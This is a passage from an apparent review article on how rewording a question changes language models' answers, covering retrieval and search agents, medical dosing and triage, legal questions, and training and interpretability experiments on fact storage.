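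In that study, rewriting made the search results worse for 34.7% of 648 finance questions and better for 18.8%. Nearly all rewrites replaced some words, but the harmful ones tended to move away from the terms used in the documents, which probably explains the worse results. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (2025) found that rewriting tended to help weaker retrievers and hurt stronger ones. Every rewriting method tested made the best retriever's results worse.

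These results measure how relevant the documents were, not whether paraphrases retrieved the same ones. Rewriting could improve the average search while making the searches for two paraphrases less alike. Perçin and colleagues did not test rewriting, but they recommended checking which part of a system is sensitive before adding it.

Another option is to search with several versions of the question and combine the results, so that less depends on any one wording. But some versions may drift from the original question. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (2026) uses scores from a reranker, a model that rescores the retrieved documents, to give less weight to versions that find irrelevant documents.

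### Agents that decide when and what to search

When a system plans its own searches, the wording of a question can affect more steps. *How You Ask Matters!* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods. One searches when the model's token probabilities and attention weights suggest uncertainty. The other, Search-o1, lets the model write search queries while it reasons. Twelve people reworded 600 questions, producing two new versions of each. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, these rewordings changed the decision whether to search in up to 55% of cases.

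Accuracy often fell as well. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model using Search-o1 and a dense retriever correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions and 43.4% of the human rewordings. Some of the rewordings were poor, which probably accounts for part of the drop. For example, one original question asked which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. The human rewording began "Who was born first director of" and ended with a typo.

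That example also shows how a small difference can grow. The agent's first two searches, for each film's director, were almost identical for both versions. By the fourth, the agent working from the human version was looking for a Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film, and its last two searches found none of the needed evidence. Across the human rewordings, the less an agent's searches resembled those for the original question, the more the retrieved documents differed (a correlation of −0.75 between similarity and divergence). Search similarity was less strongly correlated with missing the needed documents (−0.35), so many changes in the search path did no harm.

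An agent's searches can also vary when the wording of the question stays the same. *TaxoBench* (2026) ran models three times on a task of organising research papers. When the researchers supplied the papers, scores on one measure had a standard deviation of at most 0.43 percentage points. Scores varied more when agents had to find the papers themselves, because the searches returned different results. A test of reworded questions therefore needs to repeat the whole search, not just the final answer.

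Agents also don't necessarily turn the same question into the same query. In *A Picture of Agentic Search* (2026), queries that agents derived from the same question had a Jaccard similarity of 35% on one benchmark and 83% on another, but few were identical. The user's wording can also strongly influence what an agent finds. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that could inspire new research, the first search used the request as written and supplied about two-thirds of the relevant papers that an agent saw. Later searches added few.

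## Medical, legal and other high-stakes questions

A change of answer matters more when someone is about to act on it. Suppose a woman took two caplets of Extra Strength Tylenol at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. Each caplet contains 500 mg of paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen. At 2 a.m. she is still in pain, and she could ask a chatbot either of these questions:

- "I took two Extra Strength Tylenol at 8 a.m., 2 p.m. and 8 p.m. It's now 2 a.m. Can I take two more?"
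- "I've taken two Extra Strength Tylenol every six hours since 8 yesterday morning, three times so far. It's 2 a.m., so can I have the next two?"

Both questions contain the same facts. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han et al., 2026) summarises the label's rules for adults as two caplets every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. She has waited long enough since her last dose, but two more caplets would bring her 24-hour total to eight. The answer to both questions is therefore no until 8 a.m., 24 hours after her first dose.

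The second wording draws attention to the time since the last dose, and a model that checks only that would answer yes. If the answer switches to yes, she will take 4,000 mg in 24 hours, when the label allows 3,000 mg. The opposite mistake, refusing a permitted dose, would leave her in avoidable pain for some hours. Pairwise consistency counts the two mistakes equally.

Models do make errors like the one in this invented example. Kousar and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini approved a Reddit user's plan to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day. Its answer compared the plan with a daily maximum of 4,000 mg but left out the 1,000 mg limit on a single dose.

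### Settled answers and judgement calls

Dosing questions mostly have settled answers. Kousar and colleagues collected 230 everyday questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. Two people independently labelled each proposed dose as permitted, prohibited or impossible to judge without more information, and they agreed on 96.5% of the questions.

Eight models then answered each question five times in identical wording. On average, between 80.5% and 93.6% of a model's answers matched its most common answer to the question. Accuracy was much lower, at 44.8% to 62.2%. GPT-5.6-terra was the most consistent model but only 54.8% accurate. It correctly rejected 48.2% of the prohibited doses and approved 14.9%, so for most of the others it must have replied that information was missing, a less dangerous mistake. The study shows how much answers to dosing questions can vary without rewording, though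 it didn't test the effect of rewording.

A dosing question can have more than one defensible answer if it leaves something out. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) quotes a real patient who asked, "How many pills of ibuprofen can I take?" The Advil label allows up to two tablets at once and six in 24 hours, so either "two" or "six" could be correct, depending on what the patient meant. The answer can also depend on the country. *SAFE* (2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT gave a daily limit of 4,000 mg to someone taking ben-u-ron, a brand of paracetamol with a limit of 3,000 mg. Published limits for paracetamol ranged from 2,000 to 4,000 mg, and American websites tended to give the higher figures.

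Other questions are judgement calls, such as whether a week of tiredness justifies seeing a doctor or which side should win a difficult appeal. Competent professionals can disagree about these, so a changed answer may reflect a close case rather than an error. But advice that depends on phrasing instead of symptoms or facts is still a problem for the person asking.

### Reworded exam questions

Professional exams have answer keys, which makes them convenient for testing. Newton, Summers and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT-4o Really Pass Medical Science Exams?*, took 100 sample questions from the UK medical licensing exam, and three members of their team each rewrote every question. ChatGPT-4o scored 93% or 94% on the originals (the paper gives both figures) and 93%, 91% and 95% on the three rewritten sets. But it answered only 85 questions correctly in all four versions. It got one question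 wrong every time, and the other 14 right in some versions and wrong in others. Its answers to those 14 were correct just under 60% of the time.

If every question had had a 93% chance of a correct answer in each version, only about 75 would have been right all four times, so the errors were concentrated on a minority of questions. In a smaller set of 27 questions from the US exam, 15 were answered correctly in all four versions and 11 had mixed grades, but the researchers had deliberately included many questions with pictures, some of which ChatGPT-4o had already failed.

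These effects reflect more than wording. Newton and colleagues told the rewriters to change as much as possible while testing the same knowledge, and suggested changing the patient's details and the answer options. A more tempting wrong option could change the result by itself. Newton's team also asked each version only once, so some of the mixed grades could be random variation. *Performance and limitations of four large language models in genetic counseling* gives an idea of how large that variation can be. When researchers repeated questions about thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, in separate sessions, four recent models, including ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash, were 92.7% to 94.5% consistent on single-choice questions and 72% to 84% consistent on multiple-choice questions.

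*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) kept closer to the original questions. GPT-4 rephrased each of 655 licensing questions twice, changing only the writing style. Two physicians checked a fifth of the rephrased questions and found the clinical meaning unchanged. Twelve models answered all three versions of each question, but the paper reports only accuracy averaged over the versions (74% for the best model), so it doesn't show how often answers changed.

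Two studies of medical images counted how often models changed their answers when questions were reworded. *PSF-Med* (2026) reworded questions about whether a scan shows some abnormality, for example by replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung". GPT-5-mini changed 19.3% of its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 22.8%. These rates come from the 500 questions on which models had changed their answers most often, so they would probably be lower on ordinary questions. The differences between types of rewording were larger than the differences between most of the models.

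*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy but changed 8% to 23% of the answers. SlideChat, the most stable system, changed a quarter of its answers when only a framing sentence varied. It was about as accurate when the researchers removed the slide or substituted the wrong one, so it was apparently answering from the text of the question. That would make it sensitive to wording, and failing to use the slide is a more basic fault than inconsistency.

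A clearer reversal appears in *Performance of large language models in neonatal resuscitation assessments versus healthcare providers*, which includes a question in English and Chinese about the volume of fluid used to flush a dose of epinephrine into a newborn's bloodstream. DeepSeek was wrong in all three English runs and right in all three Chinese runs. ChatGPT was right in every English run but wrong in two of three Chinese runs. DeepSeek's results are unlikely to be due to chance. However, this is only one question, and its two versions came from different tests, so they may have differed in more than language.

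### Asking whether a treatment works or doesn't work

People often ask about a treatment in a way that reveals the answer they expect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the same summaries of clinical trials with both versions, so differences in document retrieval couldn't affect the answers. A language model then classified each answer by whether it described the treatment's outcome as higher, lower, the same or uncertain compared with a placebo or standard treatment.

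As a control, this study gave models the same positive question twice, and the two conclusions agreed 75.4% of the time. When one question was positive and the other negative, they agreed 72.4% of the time. So 24.6 of the 27.6 percentage points of disagreement between positive and negative questions appeared even when the wording did not change. These figures are for single questions and exclude the study's longer conversations, in which simulated users kept pressing their view.

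The remaining 3 points were statistically significant, but they may not measure the effect of wording exactly. The control repeated only positive questions. If answers to negative questions vary more when the question is repeated, some of the 3 points would be random variation. Some question pairs also differed in content, with a friend or doctor saying that the treatment worked in one version and that it didn't in the other.

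Yun and colleagues also rewrote some questions in plain language, so that "uterine carcinosarcoma" became "womb cancer". Answers to the positive and negative versions of a question disagreed about as often in plain language as in technical language. But the study compared answers only within each style, so it doesn't show whether a patient who asks about womb cancer gets the same conclusion as a doctor who asks about uterine carcinosarcoma.

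### The style of a patient's message

Patients make typing errors, write in capitals and express doubt or alarm. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such features affect medical advice. They used 61 cases of cancer patients asking questions and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions specific to one sex. They made nine changes to each message that were meant to keep the clinical facts unchanged, and gave the altered messages to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

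The researchers sampled three responses to each message and used a Llama model to label whether each response advised managing the problem at home, seeing a clinician, or using some other clinical resource. They subtracted the rate at which advice changed when they resampled responses to the original message. The table gives the remaining effect on self-care advice in percentage points. Its last column covers patients whom a model switched to self-care although clinicians had judged that they needed more than that.

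| Change to the message | Self-care advice changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

The margins of error are several points wide, so the order of the smaller effects isn't reliable. Dramatic language had the largest effect on all three kinds of advice. The rewriting may have changed the clinical picture, since it made the messages 17 or 18 words longer on average, and a vivid description of pain could suggest a more serious illness. But that should have led the models to recommend more care, and they more often recommended less.

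After most of the changes to the messages, the models' advice on whether to see a clinician shifted more for women than for men, and wrong advice not to go was more common for women. Self-care advice changed more often for men after several of the changes, but women were still more likely to get wrong advice to manage at home. With extra spaces in the message, errors were about 7% more common for women. The researchers found similar gaps when they removed all references to gender and compared patients the models inferred to be male with those inferred to be female.

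Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge relying on language models at several steps. The smaller Llama model wrote the dramatic and uncertain versions and classified the advice, although the researchers checked its work by hand. They had clinicians' judgements for only 80% of the cancer cases and 60% of the Reddit posts. Many of the questions were judgement calls, and overall accuracy on these cases did not change. In a separate test with 1,333 exam-style cases, each with a correct diagnosis, seven of the changes lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points.

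Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, reached a more favourable conclusion about typing errors. They added typos, replaced words with others that sound alike ("decease" for "disease") or deleted words, sometimes corrupting up to half the text. Performance was stable or better in 151 of 270 tests, counting losses of up to 5% as stable, and fell by more than that in the other 119. Deleting words did more harm than misspelling them, which makes sense because a reader can often recover a misspelled word but not a missing one. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of tweets, identify the condition in a medical abstract and answer questions about a patient's notes. None involved advice to a patient, and average scores can hide changes in individual answers.

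Doctors may also respond to a patient's tone, so a model that does so isn't necessarily worse than a doctor. To allow that comparison, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides treatment decisions from both clinicians and models on cases that differ in gender, style or format. According to the paper, some changes of format may hide or play down clinical information, in which case a different decision could be reasonable.

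### People asking in their own words

All the rewordings so far came from researchers or models. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, observed what people actually type. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use. They gave each participant one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache during a night at the cinema. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose a course of action, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

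When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models did far better at naming conditions than people did with the models' help.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Fewer than 34.5% of participants with a chatbot named a relevant condition in their final answers. Participants who used their normal sources had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right course of action, and most people in every group chose wrongly.

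Wording accounts for only part of these losses. The drop between the two columns of the table reflects both how people phrased their messages and what they left out. The further drop to 34.5% occurred after the model had replied, because people often didn't include its correct suggestions in their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were right, so participants had to pick out the correct ones themselves.

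Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found that users began 16 of them with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o's answers were stable when details were missing but changed easily in response to confident statements in the prompt, while missing medical history affected Gemini-1.5 Flash more.

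In the study's most striking example of inconsistency, two people sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. But the messages weren't paraphrases, because only the second person had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. GPT-4o arguably should have asked the first person how the headache began, or recommended emergency care anyway.

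To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could compare only messages that report the same symptoms. Simulated patients wouldn't be an adequate substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient, the chosen course of action was right in all ten runs or wrong in all ten for 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model. Results with real participants varied much more. Paraphrases written by a language model may similarly cover too narrow a range of what people type, which would make models look more consistent than they are in use. The human participants were also acting out a scenario rather than feeling ill, and the models date from 2024.

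### Legal questions

Many legal disputes have no settled answer, which makes it harder to interpret a change in a model's answer. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) chose close cases, using 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge had dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise each case with new names and set out the best arguments for both sides. They then asked three models who should win, 20 times per question, with identical text and a temperature of zero.

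The study counted a model as unstable on a question if even one of the 20 answers differed from the rest, which is a much stricter test than comparing two answers. Two answers to an unstable question would differ between 10% of the time, if the split is 19 to 1 (19 of the 190 possible pairs disagree), and 53% of the time, if it is 10 to 10 (100 pairs disagree).

| Model | Questions with at least one differing answer | Implied disagreement between two answers |
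|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 1.1–5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 4.3–22.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 5.0–26.5% |

The true rates for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are probably well below the upper limits, because many of their unstable questions had nearly unanimous answers. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, only differences in the weight given to each argument. None of the three models agreed with the actual court much more often than chance, and Gemini 1.5 agreed less often than chance.

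*Caveat Lector* (2024) argues that when a question is open to several legal approaches, some or all of a model's different answers may be viable, just as lawyers differ. But a litigant who receives only one of them won't know that the model could equally have favoured the other side. Someone deciding whether to appeal would be better served by being told that the case is close.

*Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested whether models can judge the ordinary meaning of legal language, using nine versions of each question with the same content. Every model was inconsistent across the versions. The largest reported change came from adding a negation to a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this changed the share of items judged to be covered by a legal term by 44 percentage points. In the version of the model trained to follow instructions,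 the share changed by 46 points.

A net shift of 46 points means that at least 46% of the judgements changed. That is well above the 26.5% upper limit for repeated questions in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study, so random variation of that size couldn't explain it. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed. The negated wording is also an extreme case, and the shift may be due less to unstable interpretations of a word than to trouble with negation or a tendency to agree.

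Some judges have already used chatbots for legal questions. According to *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026), the US judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Another judge, Joshua Deahl, used it in an animal-cruelty case to test whether it is common knowledge that a dog shut in a car for more than an hour in extreme heat will be harmed. If the answer depends on the wording of the question, a lawyer could try different wordings until one produces an answer that supports the client's case. *Prompting from the bench* calls this "prompt shopping". The other side would see only the successful wording.

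People without a lawyer face a different risk, because they may not know how to phrase a legal question correctly. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) found that models of the time often gave plausible answers to questions based on false premises. If a tenant asks how to use a right that doesn't exist, and a lawyer asks whether it exists, the two questions aren't paraphrases. But a model that answers the tenant's question as asked still fails to correct the tenant's most important mistake, which is believing that the right exists.

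## Training experiments and internal measurements that explain wording effects

Outsiders usually can't tell how a model encountered a particular fact, so researchers who want to know why wording changes an answer can write the training text themselves and train a small model on it from scratch.

### Invented people with one biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. A program turned each profile into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. The researchers trained models similar to GPT-2 on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half. To pass, a model had to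 use facts it had seen only in the biographies.

The training runs differed in how many biographies each person had and in the order of the sentences.

| Biographies per person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five different orders | 70% |
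| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

When each person had only one biography, with its sentences in a fixed order, the model learned the text almost perfectly but could answer few questions about it. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed. Varying sentence order helped more than varying wording, and doing both nearly solved the problem.

Allen-Zhu and Li attribute this to what the model learned to associate with each fact. In a fixed-order biography, the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and subject, so the model can learn to predict the employer from that combination of details instead of from the person's name. A question supplies only the name, so this association doesn't help the model answer it.

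They tested this explanation with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from the model's internal numbers. When the model had trained on one fixed-order biography per person, a probe applied just after the name identified the employer about as often as guessing would. When the model had trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe was right more than 99% of the time. The only fact that the model trained on single biographies could often supply was the birth date (33%), which always came straight after the name.

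This is strong causal evidence because the researchers changed only the training text. But they asked about each fact in only one wording, so they measured whether a model could answer a question, not whether it gave the same answer to two wordings of the same question.

Two further results suggest that real models are less restricted than the model that scored 9.7%. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half correctly, even with only one biography per person. In another run, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five shuffled biographies each, and accuracy for people with only one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though those people's biographies hadn't changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Varied text about some people can therefore help a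 model answer questions about others, at least when the texts are similar in form.

Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from follow-up work with models of up to 1 billion parameters and 20 million invented people. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied text as crucial for a model to acquire knowledge rather than memorise sentences.

### Memorised in one form, answered in another

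An experiment on models already pretrained in the ordinary way suggests the opposite. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to memorise invented facts in a single, meaningless form. Each fact consisted of a subject, an arbitrary symbol and an object, such as a woman's name, the symbol and her mother's name. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on some of the same facts in one normal wording, which in effect taught them what the symbol meant.

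Training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 for one pass over 50 of the 100 facts for each relation raised its accuracy from 36% to 76% on ten wordings not used in training. So a model can memorise a fact in only one form and still answer newly worded questions about it.

Wu and colleagues' result is compatible with Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation. In the rote-learning text, the object follows the subject directly, with no other personal details for the model to associate it with. Wu and colleagues' models had also already learned from ordinary text how differently worded questions relate to each other, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch.

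Wording still mattered after the fine-tuning. For facts left out of the fine-tuning, the average probability of the correct object rose from 0.18 to 0.79 in the wording used for training, but only from 0 to 0.17 in other wordings. The accuracy figures are higher than these probabilities because an answer counted as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the next 50 tokens.

More memorisation helped the model recall the facts in new wordings. After six passes over a set of facts about authors, the model could already complete all of them using the symbol. Fine-tuning from that point gave the correct author an average probability of 0.41 in new wordings, compared with 0.69 when fine-tuning started after 20 passes. A fact that a model recalls perfectly in one form can therefore still be weakly learned, and more repetition can make recall less sensitive to wording.

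### Facts that large models can complete but not answer

Researchers can't rewrite the training text of a commercial model, but they can guess what some of it was. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which nearly all developers train on. One fact was that the bassist Bobby Paterson helped form the Scottish band Love and Money.

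A fact counted as "encoded" if a model could supply it when given the article's text up to that point, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed after the text. It counted as "known" only if the model could also answer four questions without the article, two asking for the bassist and two for the band, all worded differently. A model passed a test if more than half of its gradable answers from eight samples were correct.

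The table gives the percentage of facts in each category.

| Model | Not encoded or known | Encoded, but not known even with reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Known without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

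The smallest model had not learned most of the facts. GPT-5 could supply about 95% of them in context, but without reasoning it answered all four questions correctly for only about 62%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the best models' main problem is recalling facts, not storing them.

Part of the gap comes from the definitions, because a fact has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded but all four to count as known. Suppose a model had an independent 85% chance of passing each test. It would then encode about 98% of facts (1 − 0.15²) but know only about 52% (0.85⁴), even though the tests were equally hard. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the actual effect should be smaller. The article's text may also help a model guess a fact it never stored.

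Questions that reversed the article's direction were harder, however. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9% of encoded facts, but both reverse questions for only 74%. The difference disappeared in multiple-choice questions, so the models could often recognise an answer that they couldn't produce. Facts from little-read pages were also harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of them and 99.5% of facts from popular pages, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts from little-read pages, compared with 84.6% of those from popular pages.

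Small changes in wording had no such effect on average. Calderon and colleagues used pairs of questions in which one stayed close to the article's phrasing and the other was more conversational. They ran 104 comparisons and found no significant difference. This is evidence against the idea that models generally do better when a question repeats the words of their training text, but it doesn't show that individual answers stayed the same.

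In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts the models had encoded but did not know, and at most about 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This fits the earlier results for Qwen-3, where reasoning did not make the larger models' answers more consistent on SimpleQA's obscure facts.

### Changing a fact through one wording

Fact editing is another way to study storage. Researchers alter some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one query, then try other wordings. They might make a model answer "Glasgow" to "Anne Redpath passed away in" and then see how it completes "Anne Redpath's life ended in". The paraphrase score is

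$$\text{paraphrase score} = \frac{\text{rewordings that return the new answer}}{\text{rewordings tested}}.$$

If all wordings drew on a single stored record of the fact, the new answer should appear about as often for the rewordings as for the edited query. If each wording had its own copy, the new answer should almost never appear for the rewordings.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this with ParaRel's templates. For each wording of a fact, they identified the neurons (small computing units inside the model) that contributed most to the answer, then measured how many of those neurons mattered for more than one wording. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 77% of facts had little overlap under all three methods of finding the neurons. The cut-off for "little overlap" is a matter of judgement, but even the facts above it shared fewer than a fifth of their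 neurons on average.

The researchers then edited the weights of the neurons they had found. The table shows their results for Llama 3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows the rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts | Neurons edited | Edited wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More overlap | Those for one wording | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 7% |
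| Little overlap | Those for one wording | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.86 | 8% |
| Little overlap | Those for any wording | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 93% |
| Little overlap | Those most active across wordings | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 14% |

When the wordings shared more neurons, an edit worked on other wordings almost as often as on the edited one, but it usually didn't carry over when they shared few. Editing every neuron involved in any wording raised the paraphrase score but badly damaged the model. Editing only neurons that were strongly and steadily active across wordings worked nearly as well and did much less damage. The model therefore seems to store these facts at least partly in neurons that the wordings share.

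The evidence has several weaknesses. The edits worked for only about 30% of facts even in the edited wording, so the method is crude. Chen and colleagues also sorted facts by how many neurons their wordings shared and then edited those neurons, which makes a low paraphrase score for the second group unsurprising. They chose the neurons in the last row using the same wordings they tested, so the result may not extend to new wordings. *Multilingual Knowledge Editing with Language-Agnostic Factual Neurons* (2024) also found that edits worked better when researchers used several paraphrases instead of one sentence to locate the neurons.

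It is also uncertain whether these neurons store facts. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) used the same kind of search to find neurons for grammar in BERT, and most were in the same top layers as the supposed fact neurons. Some neurons that differ between two wordings may therefore be processing the sentence's form. If so, a failed edit could have changed how the model handles one phrasing without changing the fact.

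### Similar sentences, different answers

A model's internal representation of a query depends heavily on the query's wording. Elazar and colleagues filled ParaRel's templates with different subjects, recorded BERT's last-layer representations at the blank, and clustered them. The clusters mostly matched the templates rather than the subjects. The representation for "The capital of Wales is" was closer to that of the same sentence about another country than to that of a differently worded query about Wales.

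Clustering by template does not appear to explain inconsistent answers. If it did, relations with stronger clustering should have less consistent answers, but the correlation between clustering and consistency was close to zero for every model except one version of BERT-large, where it was about 0.4. BERT-large's answers about the capital relation were also highly consistent, even though that relation clustered mainly by template.

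This can happen because the direction in which a rewording moves the internal representation $h$ matters as well as the distance. Liu and Chu's upper bound leaves direction out. Including it gives, approximately,

$$\Delta \log p \approx \|\nabla_h \log p\| \, \|\Delta h\| \cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the direction that raises the answer's probability fastest. Two representations can be far apart without affecting the answer if the angle is close to 90 degrees, and clustering measures only distance.

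Yu and colleagues instead measured something directly related to the answer. They took the internal numbers at each layer and converted them into token probabilities, as though the model had stopped there. For layer $\ell$, they calculated

$$D_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{right}) - \log p_\ell(\text{wrong}),$$

using the first token of the correct answer and the first token of the wrong answer that the paraphrase produced. With the original question, the preference for the right answer grew in the later layers. With the paraphrase, the later layers came to favour the wrong one.

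The study shows this for only three paraphrases, all chosen because the answer changed. The last layer determines the output, so it had to rank a different answer first in each case. Only the earlier layers provide new information, and they suggest that the model reached an answer late. They don't show why it reached the wrong one. A near-tie, a failed recall or a misread question could all produce the same pattern.

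Yu and colleagues also found that the representation of a question together with its answer moved further when the paraphrase caused an error. But a wrong answer is different text, which would increase the distance whatever caused the error.

### Knowledge that doesn't reach the answer

A model's internal numbers sometimes favour the right answer even when its output doesn't. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, defined knowledge of a fact by how well some score ranks the possible answers:

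$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates an answer, or internal, such as the output of a probe. The researchers say the model has hidden knowledge if the best internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than any external one.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. The probe's $K$ was higher than the best external score for every model and relation, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 but only 14% for Llama 3.

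One example question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The right answer had the higher generation probability in three pairs and the higher probe score in all eight.

For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, so the researchers added the correct answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. For these questions, a low any-correct rate would not mean that the model lacked the information.

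However, ranking a supplied answer is a recognition task, which is easier than producing the answer. The probe also needs training on correct and incorrect answers to other questions, so it may detect general signs of a plausible answer as well as knowledge of the fact.

Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages $K$ over every paraphrase of a question, but they used only one wording to save computation. They therefore showed that a model can hold information that its answer doesn't reflect, but not that rewording the question would make the answer reflect it.

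### Four explanations compared

These experiments bear on four possible reasons why a model changes its answer when a question is reworded.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers have checked |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | It fails even when given the original text, and reasoning rarely helps | Confirmed for most facts in the smallest model, but few in the best ones |
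| It learned the fact in one form | More varied training text improves its answers | Confirmed with invented biographies, but not with real training text |
| It stored the fact but can't reach it from some wordings | A probe finds the right answer even under the wording that fails | Probes found unexpressed answers, but under one wording only |
| Two answers are nearly tied | Answers change most often when their probabilities are close | Mostly indirect evidence |

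A lack of knowledge accounts for much of the inconsistency in small models. Elazar and colleagues compared versions of RoBERTa trained on different amounts of text. As the training text increased from 10 million to 1 billion tokens, accuracy rose from 17.3% to 38.0% and pairwise consistency from 29.8% to 50.6%. A version trained on 1 million tokens didn't fit the trend, with 37.1% consistency, but it was also a much smaller model. For the best recent models, a lack of knowledge doesn't explain inconsistency on Wikipedia facts well, though it could still explain much of the inconsistency on more obscure facts.

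The idea that models learn facts in one form has the best causal support, but mainly for large differences in form, such as the order of facts in a biography. It correctly predicts that models have trouble with reversed questions. It also seems to predict that models do better on average when a question is close to the source's wording, but Calderon and colleagues found no sign of that.

If a model stores a fact but can't retrieve it from some wordings, all wordings might depend on one record that some of them fail to retrieve, or different wordings might depend on partly different records. The editing results favour the second explanation, since a new answer often failed to carry over to other wordings. The success of reasoning fits either explanation, because the intermediate steps could supply a cue that the question lacked.

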